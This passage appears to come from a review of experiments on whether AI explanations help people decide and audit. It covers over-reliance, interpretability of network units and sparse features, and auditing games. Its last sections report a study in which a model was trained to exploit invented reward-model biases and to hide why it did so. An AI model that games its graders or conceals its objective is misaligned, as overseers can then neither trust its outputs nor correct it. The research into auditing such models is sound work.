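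If an explanation persuades the officer to accept every prediction, the team's score rises to 80. The explanation seems to have helped, although the officer no longer contributes anything. With a weaker AI, the same explanation would do harm. If the AI were right in only 60 cases, and the officer still followed right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time, the team would get 54 + 8 = 62 cases right. Accepting every prediction would lower this to 60.

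An experiment with an AI much better than its users can't show whether an explanation gave them insight or merely persuaded them. Bansal and colleagues found this weakness in earlier research. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. In all eight studies they compared, explanations had raised the team's accuracy, but the AI would have done better by itself.

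*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that the usual definitions of reliance also judge a person's decision by its outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even though this will count as over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge people by whether they follow whichever of the two they can expect to do better.

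### Explanations from an AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2018 survey on intelligible AI, designed an experiment to discourage people from blindly trusting the AI. Mechanical Turk workers either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered LSAT questions. The researchers chose items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, close to what people had scored alone in pilot studies. Review readers earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

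Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence (such as 62.7%), and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either words that LIME highlighted or a phrase that one of the researchers picked out. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, while others also supported its second choice. An "adaptive" version included the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

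On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. On the other two tasks, people working with the AI also did better than either did alone, but no kind of explanation helped significantly more than showing the AI's confidence without one.

Explanations of the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right. When it was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and the LSAT, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

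On beer reviews, even people who saw adaptive explanations prepared by a researcher were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, though more of them rated the AI's help as useful (70% compared with 57%).

These results are encouraging for human-AI teamwork but not for explanations, which helped no more than a single percentage showing the AI's confidence. However, confidence scores cannot help people catch the mistakes that the AI makes confidently, and those are the mistakes for which people most need an explanation.

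### Preferring an explanation and deciding well with it

Many of the experiments on understanding asked people to predict a model's output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether the results of such experiments carry over to real decisions. They showed people photographs of meals, and a simulated AI predicted whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four meals it had identified as similar.

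In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% of them said they would rather work with the AI that showed similar meals. In another experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw advice with explanations. Of those 65, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, they got the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredients.

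A developer who relied on the prediction test would have found no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation, and one who asked the decision-makers which kind they preferred would have chosen the worse one. The researchers suspect that the prediction test forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it.

Explanations did improve decisions in this experiment. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice, and 74% with advice and explanations. The AI alone was slightly more accurate, at 75%.

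If people ignore explanations, a designer can try to make them think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to improve a meal by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI was again right about 75% of the meals. Some of the 199 participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

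| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first reduced over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions from 64% to 48%. But people who never saw those suggestions still did much better on the same meals. The score across all meals hardly changed, so people who had to think first probably also rejected more good advice.

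People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. These designs also worked better for people who enjoy demanding mental work. If a hospital introduced such a design, its staff might therefore dislike it, and those least inclined to check the AI's answers might benefit least.

### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly

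g = (team's average score − comparison score) / standard deviation

A g of 0.5 means that the team did better by half a standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. Teams did better than people working alone, with an average g of 0.64. They did worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, with an average g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison makes the teams look slightly worse than they were, because the better of the two was picked after the results were known and sometimes did better by luck.

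Showing people the AI's explanations made no significant difference to how well they and the AI decided together, and neither did showing its confidence. The results varied widely between experiments, so explanations may still have helped on some tasks. But Vaccaro and colleagues think the evidence is clear enough for researchers to give explanations less attention and to study how people and AI should divide the work.

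The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, teams beat them both by 0.46. When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI by 0.54. One pair of results in the review makes the contrast plain:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

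Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, human review of individual decisions will become less useful as AI systems outperform the people who check them, unless explanations help those people judge when to trust the AI.

### Faster work with highlighted words

The favourable experiments help to show when explanations might make people and AI decide better together. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, asked online workers to sort book descriptions into nine categories and to judge whether film reviews were positive. Some texts had three highlighted words that were important to a model's answer, but the workers never saw the answer.

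Schmidt and Biessmann wanted one measure for both speed and accuracy, and chose the information transfer rate:

rate = I(worker's answers, true answers) / average time per text

Here I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much a worker's answer reveals about the true one. For a question with two equally likely answers, it is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The table shows results for the better of two highlighting methods.

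| | Books, plain | Books, highlighted | Films, plain | Films, highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.7% | 65.9% | 78.0% | 84.5% |
| Seconds per text | 8.67 | 8.12 | 8.91 | 6.66 |
| Bits per second | 0.165 | 0.197 | 0.028 | 0.060 |

The rate rose by 19% for books and 113% for films. Accuracy for films rose by only 6.5 percentage points, but the rate counts bits of information per unit of time, so it depends on both accuracy and speed. If workers made both kinds of mistake equally often, an answer would carry about 0.24 bits at 78.0% accuracy and 0.38 bits at 84.5%, which is 58% more. Workers also took a quarter less time, which raises the rate by another third. Together, these changes multiply the rate by about 2.1 (1.58 × 1.34).

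The benefit depended on which words the researchers highlighted. When they highlighted random words in the book descriptions, the rate fell by 4.5%.

Even so, the highlights did not produce complementary performance. The model was right about 86% of the time for books and 87% for films on its own test data, so the workers would have done better by copying its answers if they had been able to see them.

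Schmidt and Biessmann also found signs of over-reliance in the task with the larger gain. They recalculated the transfer rate using the model's answers instead of the true ones, then divided the new rate by the original. A ratio above 1 means that people's answers follow the model more closely than the truth. For film reviews, the ratio rose from 0.71 without highlights to 1.2 with three words highlighted, so the highlights led people to repeat some of the model's mistakes.

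The paper calls the faster sorting a gain in "audit productivity", but the workers were labelling texts, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the model.

### Explanations that make checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people over-rely on AI when checking its answer takes too much effort. They note that in most earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

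On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance, and people also seemed to get more answers right. It had no clear effect on 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes, which people could more easily solve themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but did not help, because they were hard to follow through the maze.

The researchers then made the mistakes easier to see by changing the colour of the path after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

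People in these experiments checked the AI when checking took little effort or mattered enough to them, rather than deferring out of habit. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because the researchers made sure that the explanation exposed every mistake. A SHAP chart for a patient with pneumonia has no sign of error as clear as a path through a wall.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. For example, checking a proposed path through a maze is quicker than finding one. Similarly, if an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm it. Highlighted praise in a film review is much weaker evidence that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

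Even a poor AI would be useful if people could verify its explanations. Suppose the AI is right 10% of the time, and a person who is right 50% of the time can always recognise its correct answers. The person accepts those and decides the other cases alone, so the team is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time.

Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that explanations allowed verification in five of these, and all five teams achieved complementary performance. Of the other 24 teams, 21 did not achieve it. The remaining three did, but people working with the AI had also achieved it without explanations.

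The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. One of their five successes, a study of quiz players, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, including Weld, had listed it as a case where the AI would have done better alone. They also said that the study did not report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions it used.

If the account is right, explanations help little with many of the decisions that worry people most. A judge, for example, cannot use an explanation to verify that a defendant will commit a crime next year. Fok and Weld apply their argument only to single decisions, and they expect explanations to be more useful for auditing and debugging. An auditor who wants to know how an AI works needs a faithful explanation, whereas a highlighted path through a maze helps someone check the answer even if the AI found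 the exit another way.

### The knowledge that people bring

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a related conclusion from a formal argument. Let f(x) be the right answer for a case x, and g(x) the model's answer. The model is wrong whenever

f(x) ≠ g(x)

Most explanations are derived from g. They can teach a person what the model does, but someone who knows nothing about f cannot tell where g differs from f. Explanations can therefore produce complementary performance only if people contribute some knowledge of the task, which the paper calls intuition. For a scan of a possible prostate cancer, this includes knowing where the prostate is. The doctors who rejected the asthma rule needed the same kind of knowledge, because nothing in the rule itself showed that it was dangerous.

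In the researchers' experiments, people agreed with a model more often when they could not use intuition, and when the model's explanation matched what they already believed. The second result suggests a risk, because the explanation and the belief can both be wrong.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes from personal details or professions from short biographies. One participant overruled the AI's prediction of a truck driver's income because they knew the job can pay well.

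LIME explanations did not improve decisions in this study, and they increased over-reliance. People did better when they saw two similar cases with both the model's prediction and the true answer, and these teams outperformed either people or the AI alone. In the formal argument's terms, such examples are evidence about f as well as g. They helped even though they don't let anyone verify an answer outright, so Fok and Weld's account may be a little too strict. But the study was small, and thinking aloud may have made people more careful than usual. Buçinca and colleagues suspected the same effect when they asked 11 people to think aloud about the meals.

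Measuring accuracy on single cases also misses how colleagues use explanations with one another. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people who worked with machine learning in industry. Interpretability work often involved people in different roles comparing their understanding of a model, partly to build trust in one another. The pneumonia team did something similar when it took the asthma rule to its doctors. An experiment with one person at a screen would miss these conversations, though interviews can't show whether they lead to better models.

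### Working with language models

When a language model argues for its answer in writing, the argument might make the answer easier to check or just more persuasive.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included the AI's score by itself, and in these the teams did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The older pattern therefore still holds with much more capable systems, although the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

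Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which was not the case in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues report no link between explanations and complementary performance. Persuasive explanations from an AI that is better than its users would produce this combination of results, as with the loan officer who accepted everything. But the analysis was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Teams did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

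Studies of written reasoning suggest that it increases agreement with an AI partly through persuasion. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), researchers gave participants a relevant fact and told them that the AI did not have it. Participants agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions when they saw only its answer, 81.3% when they also read a brief version of its reasoning, and 81.7% when they read the full version. The reasoning could not have taken the missing fact into account, so it gave people no good reason to disregard that fact.

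*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and higher agreement was associated with catching fewer errors. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews research finding that explanations can increase people's reliance on language models, while expressions of uncertainty can reduce it.

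The main exception is the 2026 LSAT study, in which people scored 72.5% with a language model's explanations. They accepted 89.2% of the model's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. These figures fit a model that was right 60% of the time (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5), so people with its help scored about 12 percentage points higher than the model alone. Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on the same kind of question, but their comparison group saw the AI's confidence, which may account for part of the difference.

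This success fits Fok and Weld's account, because the explanations were arguments that people could check. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the model's wrong answers.

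## How well do people understand the parts of a neural network?

LIME, SHAP and written explanations all concern a network's answers. Finding a fault inside the network, or editing it out as the AI agent does in Barez's imagined clinic, requires knowing what the network's parts do. Researchers call the study of these parts mechanistic interpretability.

Much of the early work was on single units. A convolutional image network processes a photograph in layers, each with many small filters. Each filter slides across the image and produces a grid of numbers, which are high wherever the image matches a certain pattern. Researchers usually count one filter as one unit. The average of its grid is the unit's activation, which measures how strongly the unit responds to the image. GoogLeNet, an image network from the mid-2010s, has roughly 7,000 units.

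### Describing a unit by what activates it

The simplest way to describe a unit is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that activate the unit most. If they all show birds, the unit probably responds to something about birds. But each photograph contains many things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would also show beaks, claws and sky, so someone looking at them could not tell which of these features the unit responds to.

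Feature visualization is meant to solve this problem by creating an image for the unit. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η × ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation and η sets the step size. After thousands of steps, the image should contain only what the unit responds to. In practice, the plain method produces images close to noise, so researchers add constraints that make them look more natural. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ask whether these images still show what the network detects.

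Both methods show only the extremes of what a unit responds to, while an auditor needs a description that also holds for ordinary images. Suppose an auditor wants to stop a skin-lesion model from relying on ink marks, and finds a unit whose strongest responses are all to images showing ink. If the unit also responds weakly to dark hair, switching it off will change the model's answers for patients with hairy skin. If many ink marks don't activate it, other units must be detecting those marks, and the fault will remain. The auditor can rely on the description "ink" only if it predicts how the unit responds to new images.

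### The forced-choice test

Borowski and colleagues turned this requirement into an experiment. A participant sees reference images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, and uses them to pick which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

People were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images from feature visualization, and close to chance without references. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The study had included photographs only as a baseline for feature visualization to beat.

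Only ten people took part in this experiment. A second, with 23 people, found no significant difference between participants who knew about such networks and those who did not. The researchers also made the task as easy as possible by choosing new photographs with extreme activations, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to an average.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 on a much larger scale. They thought bigger networks might be easier to understand, because each unit would have to represent fewer things. They compared nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of these passed the researchers' attention checks.

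People were right about 80% of the time with photographs, whichever network the unit came from. They did worse with synthetic images for every network the researchers tested that way. A network's size and training data made no practical difference, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. In the easy version, the new photographs came from the very top and bottom of the unit's activation range. In the next version, the more strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, meaning it activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the images did. The two hardest versions used the 95th and 85th percentiles.

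Accuracy fell sharply at the first of these steps. People shown synthetic references were then close to chance. People shown photographs did better, but their accuracy declined as the percentile fell. Even an image at the 99th percentile activates the unit unusually strongly, since only about 13,000 of the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet would activate it more. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

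The results on the harder test probably mean that people had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme images without understanding its general behaviour. The test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the extreme and to something else just below it, but the researchers looked for a separate peak in the activations and found that they tapered off smoothly. Auditors should worry about this lack of general understanding because most of the images a model processes in use are not extreme.

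The study tested one unit at a time, although a network's answer depends on many units. It covered only image models, and the participants were crowd workers who never had to say what a unit detected or whether it was a fault. A radiologist might do better with a network trained on X-rays. Borowski and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule this out, because the experts in it knew about neural networks rather than the subject of the images.

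### An inflated baseline

A later experiment found that even the 80% overstated how well people understood the units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should therefore have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a newer design that divides the image into patches).

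Participants could still see the weakly activating references and work by elimination. If those showed corn and one of the new photographs did too, the other photograph was probably the answer. Elimination worked better for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32, so it also distorted the comparison between them. In 2023 ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 about 27 above its own, which reverses their order.

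The correction also matters for automated tests. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces a score for the interpretability of units that needs no human participants. According to the project's website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score reproduces the 2023 ranking of the networks. If elimination distorted that ranking, a score that matches it closely is probably distorted too.

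### Why researchers turned to sparse features

The forced-choice experiments assume that a network gives each concept its own unit. People's scores suggest that this is partly true, but many units respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. A layer with two units can hold three concepts in this way (the numbers are invented):

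| Concept in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | −1 | 0 |
| Snow | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bridge | 0.5 | −0.87 |

Someone who studied only unit 1 would find snow and bridges among its top images and could not say what the unit meant. The two activations together identify the concept. To test for snow, we multiply each activation by its number in the snow row and add the results. An image of snow gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1, while a dog or a bridge gives −0.5. If we count negative results as zero, the test responds only to snow.

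If all three concepts appear together, their activations cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case because most concepts are rare.

In a real network nobody knows the rows of this table in advance. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the activations of one layer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe it with two equations, which in simplified notation are

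fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (a − b) + cᵢ)

â = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The first equation calculates the strength fᵢ of each feature from the layer's activations, a. The second rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' patterns, dᵢ. In the example above, a has two numbers and there are three features. Both wᵢ and dᵢ are the concept's row in the table, and b and cᵢ are zero.

During training, the computer adjusts w, d, b and c to minimise

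‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, such as 32. A sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has units. Those that Zhang and Wang examined had between 4,000 and 128,000 features.

The underlying mathematics is decades old, but Barez and colleagues report that researchers had applied it to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. The method has largely replaced the study of single units in this kind of work. The training objective does not require the features to be meaningful to people, so researchers have to test that separately.

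### Can people understand sparse features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested features of a small language model by asking people to find the intruder among five short pieces of text. Four of the texts activate the feature and have the activating words highlighted. The intruder does not activate the feature, but some of its words are highlighted too. Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

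Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. When the four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations, the average rose to 78%. People therefore understand sparse features best at their strongest activations. The units of 2023 had the same weakness, apparently in a more severe form. The participants were the authors, who know such features well, so other people may do worse.

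For image networks, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that people could not solve by ruling out options. People saw nine photographs that strongly activated a sparse feature, heat maps of where it was active in them, and a synthetic image. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the spot with the strongest activation scores 100. The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about six vision transformers.

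| Network | Trained on | Location score | Confidence in descriptions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train for general use. All of them scored below ViT-B, an older kind of network of the same size. People's descriptions of these models' features fitted the images less well and agreed less with one another. This result comes from a better test and supports the main finding of 2023, that more capable networks were no easier to understand.

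The paper also concludes that capability does not trade off against interpretability, but this conclusion is less certain. None of its nine correlations between the two was statistically significant, but seven were negative, and with only six networks a correlation had to be very strong to reach significance. Features that were active in a small part of the image were much easier to understand. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did better than its predecessor.

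People were most confident about DINOv2, the network whose features they located worst. An auditor could therefore feel sure of a wrong description. Studies that rely on ratings have the same problem. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated synthetic images of 100 sparse features, and a newer visualization method was rated clearest. The raters did not have to predict what would activate a feature, and Hase and Bansal found no sign that people predict better when they rate an explanation highly.

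Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that larger sets of features sometimes matched human concepts less well. They used pairs of synthetic images that differed in exactly one attribute and checked whether the corresponding features changed with it. Zhang and Wang found that the features that contribute most to the rebuilt activations tend to be harder to interpret and are more often near-duplicates, so a random sample of features can look clearer than the ones an auditor most needs to understand.

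### Labels written by language models

Nobody can study 100,000 features by hand. Researchers therefore show a language model the texts that most activate a feature and ask it for a short label, such as "mentions of cats". To score the label, they give it to a language model, often a different one, and ask it to predict the feature's behaviour on other texts. There are three common versions:

- In simulation, the model predicts the activation for every word, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
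- In detection, it says whether a text activates the feature anywhere.
- In fuzzing, it says whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.

In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features of a medical search model and judged whether each feature would activate on a given passage. Their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the 30 features came from the 60 with the best scores, so the result doesn't show how good the labels usually are.

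Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, got a much less favourable result when they chose units at random. Researchers often ask people only whether a label fits a unit's top images. The label "animal" would pass that check for a unit that responds only to dogs, because every top image shows an animal. Oikarinen and colleagues instead tested 200 units in two image networks using images from the whole range of activations. Crowd workers marked which images contained the labelled concept, and the researchers compared those marks with the unit's responses.

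The average correlations for five labelling methods were between 0.12 and 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations were low partly because the crowd workers made mistakes, about 13% of the time in a pilot. But when an AI model marked the images instead, the best method still reached only 0.24 on one network and 0.30 on the other. Methods that used large language models did no better than simpler ones, perhaps because they described only the strongest activations. The study tested ordinary units, and the researchers think such methods may work better on sparse features.

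Automated scores mostly agree with human scores about which features or labels are good. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.85 between people's accuracy at spotting intruders and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. In *C²R* (2026), three people's scores for 30 features had a correlation of 0.74 with GPT-5-mini's. For Oikarinen and colleagues' image units, the automated scores ranked the five labelling methods the same way as crowd workers did for one network, and similarly for the other.

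### High scores for the wrong reasons

A score's agreement with people does not prove that it measures the quality of a label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2, an early language model. The tests came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature labels and scores. The site's software cut each activating text around the word with the strongest activation, so that word was nearly always in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked can score very well on this test without using the label.

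Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on texts where the right answer is "yes" and texts where it is "no". The rule scored 0.979, and the language models that had read the labels scored 0.838. The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the least certain marks were placed at random, the rule's score would fall to 0.880, still slightly above the language models' score.

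Only a few texts could reveal whether the language models used this shortcut, and those texts showed no sign of it. The labels also contained information about the activations. On ordinary text cut at random points, one AI model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it read the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. But a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that ignores the label can beat it, and Chen recommends that researchers always report the score of the best such rule too.

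A second problem is that a high average score for feature labels cannot show that researchers have found anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had learned nothing, because their parameters were random numbers. In many cases, the labels for these models' features scored about as well as labels for trained models. Many of the features responded to a single word, which made them easy to label. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words.

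### What a feature detects and what it does

Most of these labels describe what activates a feature, but an auditor also needs to know how the feature changes the model's output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that investigates both. It tries different texts to find what activates a feature, then strengthens the feature and records which words the model becomes more likely to produce. In their illustrative example, a feature responds to words about cats and makes affectionate words such as "cute" more likely.

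The agent also describes how the two sides are connected, and another language model scores that description. On 40 features, these scores correlated at 0.81 and 0.78 with the ratings of two researchers experienced in this work.

Among features for which the agent had reliable descriptions of both sides, the two descriptions differed in meaning 70.7% of the time. A feature labelled "questions about medication" might make a chatbot more cautious or more willing to give a dose, and the label would be equally accurate either way. To find out which, an auditor would have to change the feature's strength and see how the chatbot's answers change.

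## Can human auditors find an objective that a language model hides?

Labelling features is only one part of an audit. The auditors of a language model start without knowing which features matter or whether the model has a serious fault. Nobody can score their work afterwards, because there is no list of the faults they should have found. To make scoring possible, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask other people to find it.

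### Why auditors need an answer key

An audit can report problems that are not real, and it can miss problems that are. The first kind of mistake is fairly easy to measure. If an auditor reports ten problems, other people can investigate all ten and find that, say, eight are real. For the second kind, we would need to know the audit's coverage:

coverage = real faults found / all real faults in the model

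In an ordinary model, nobody knows the bottom number. Eight real faults could be all of them or a tenth of them.

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a particular fault, and a second group investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. Researchers usually call the groups the red team and the blue team, and the altered model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory animals. Evan Hubinger proposed a version with an attacker, an auditor and a judge in *Automating Auditing* (2021). Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that planting the fault provides a reliable ground truth, so researchers can measure the share of planted faults that auditors find as well as their false alarms.

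The ground truth covers only what the red team planted. If training also gave the model an unintended fault, the auditors can miss it and still win.

Researchers also use these games to compare tools. As *Would this change your answer?* explains, they measure a tool by its uplift, which is how much more often auditors find the fault when they have the tool than when they don't. Uplift resembles Barez and colleagues' debugging utility, except that the auditor has to find the fault but not repair it.

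### A model trained to please its graders

The best-known auditing game comes from Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), on which Marks was a lead author. The planted fault was based on a weakness in a common way of training chatbots. People rate a chatbot's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

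The red team made up 52 such mistakes. For example, reward models supposedly gave high scores to any recipe that included chocolate, even one for an omelette. The team then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in three ways:

- They trained it on invented blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that described the 52 mistakes as facts. This taught the model about the mistakes but did not make it exploit them.
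- They trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes.
- They trained it never to admit why it did so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. Without this training, it readily admitted that it wanted a high score.

The finished model also exploited the five mistakes it had not practised exploiting, and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. These behaviours have nothing in common except that the model had learned that reward models rate them highly. The researchers therefore concluded that it had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. The inference is reasonable, because 47 separate habits would not explain why the model exploited the other five mistakes. But Marks notes that the model was sometimes confused about its objective, for example treating a reward model as a component of a language model.

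Marks estimates that building this model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work by one person, and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

### Four teams with different access

The four blue teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. After an open-ended investigation, they learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to mistakes in reward models and identify the 52 mistakes.

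VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, based on interviews with Marks and Hubinger, reports that three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies. According to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, one reader's notes on the research, only two teams were allowed to use sparse autoencoders.

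| Team | Model's weights | Training data | Sparse autoencoders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both won |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Won |
| 4 | No | No | No | Failed |

Marks told VentureBeat that such audits take a team "a few days", but one researcher on the best team found the decisive evidence in 90 minutes.

All three winners found the same evidence, the invented documents about reward models, which made up a very small part of the training data. A team that found these documents could get the whole list of 52 mistakes by reading them or by asking the model what it knew about the subject. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise attributes the teams' success largely to the training data.

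### How one researcher found the documents

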